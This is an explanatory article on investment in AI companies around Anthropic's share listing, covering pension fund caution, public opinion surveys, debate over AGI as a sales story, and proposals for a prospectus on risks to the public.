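The People's Pension, a British fund, cut American shares from 53 to 49 per cent of its global share portfolio in 2026, compared with 64 per cent in its benchmark index, according to World Journal's *美股太貴、AI持股太集中*. Britain's pensions regulator has told trustees to look for AI risk in property, energy and infrastructure as well as technology shares, Arab48 reported in October. Individuals in Estonia couldn't take part in Anthropic's listing, but Swedbank's pension funds bought about €6.26 million of the shares for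 their savers, according to Äripäev's *Swedbanki pensionifondid said Anthropicu aktsiaid 6,26 miljoni euro eest* (2026).

Taxpayers might also become shareholders directly. Mafinyani noted that in June Trump said his administration was exploring stakes in OpenAI and xAI, and called the idea almost "a partnership with the American public".

### What people expect from AI

Professional investors have become more cautious about how much of their money depends on AI. The consulting firm Marsh surveyed 430 institutions that together manage more than $5 trillion, and a third planned to hold fewer American shares over the next 12 months, twice as many as a year earlier. Marsh linked their concern to the weight of a few technology companies in US indexes. Investors can be cautious without doubting the technology, since they may expect strong profit growth and still think the shares are too expensive.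 Mikkel Svenstrup, chief investment officer of the Danish pension fund ATP, told the Financial Times that prices already reflect expectations of strong profit growth over the next few years.

Individual investors' orders for Anthropic shares suggest much more enthusiasm, but they don't show what the buyers expect from AI. Someone who believes in AGI places the same order as someone who hopes to sell at a profit on the first day of trading. People who expect to receive only part of their order may also ask for more shares than they want.

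The wider public is less enthusiastic. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults about the increased use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned; respondents could also say they felt both equally. In a Pew survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024, 64 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Both surveys came before the rapid progress of 2026, so opinions may have changed since.

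Many people therefore seem to have accepted the forecast that AI will do people's work, but see it as a threat. Most people depend on wages, while investors gain from AI's work as shareholders. Promising to automate most jobs can attract investment, but it can also create opposition that makes the promise harder to keep. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* reported that Anthropic was discussing the backlash with investors before the listing, and the voters who opposed data centres in November may slow their construction.

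Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, blamed the media for part of the anxiety. Fortune (2026) quoted his view that people now judge the economy by sensational content on their phones instead of by economic data. But leaders of AI companies have themselves warned of lost jobs and even extinction, so people who are worried may just believe them.

### AGI as a sales story

In *AI Generated Business*, a 2024 report for the AI Now Institute, Brian Merchant argued that AGI had been a powerful way to attract money before OpenAI had a working business. His best example is Altman's "soft promise" that a future AI would work out how to repay investors, which turned the lack of a business plan into a reason to invest. The criticism was stronger then, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since earned tens of billions of dollars from products that people use today.

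In a 2025 essay for MIT Technology Review, *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Will Douglas Heaven compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory because the idea is vague enough to survive failed predictions and believers can always move the date. Investors have provided some good evidence of that vagueness. Garg thought AI had reached AGI by the middle of 2025, Amodei said in February 2026 that it hadn't, and Sequoia published two essays within about a month that contradicted each other on whether it had arrived.

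Heaven's comparison fits the claim that "AGI is coming" much better than it fits narrower claims, which evidence can disprove. The length of the tasks AI can complete, which METR measures, could have stopped rising, and Amodei's forecast of trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030 will turn out right or wrong.

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, was more concerned with people who don't buy the shares. In *The short seller’s argument nobody on the coming mega IPO roadshow wants* (2026), he called for a second prospectus covering the risks to the public. An ordinary prospectus describes how buyers might lose money. If a company's product put a million people out of work and doubled its profits, the only risk to shareholders from the job losses would be a political reaction. Anthropic's filing mentions catastrophic risks to humanity, but mainly as one of many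 things that could harm the business.

A second prospectus would need someone to check it. Investors can sue a company that misleads them about its accounts, but a worker who lost a job to AI would find it hard to show which company was responsible or what it should have disclosed. If no regulator checked the prospectus and no one could sue over it, companies might fill it with general warnings, as they often do for shareholders.

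Supporters of AGI investment can reply that the sceptics have been wrong about the technology. In February 2026 the market strategist Ed Yardeni was still saying that language models "don’t have a clue about what words actually mean". Nine months later, a mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasts that sounded like salesmanship in 2024 look much more reasonable now, and people who dismissed every claim because the speaker had shares to sell would have missed the technology's progress.

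Investors can be right about the technology and still not make a profit. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5 per cent between 6 October and 20 November 2026, according to UA.News, while AI was solving famous problems in mathematics. The company's chief executive had left, and investors were worried about debt and data centres.

Garg made a similar point about the internet. The dot-com crash wiped out many companies whose investors had correctly predicted that the internet would transform business. Those investors gained nothing from being right, while Google and Amazon later made fortunes from the internet.
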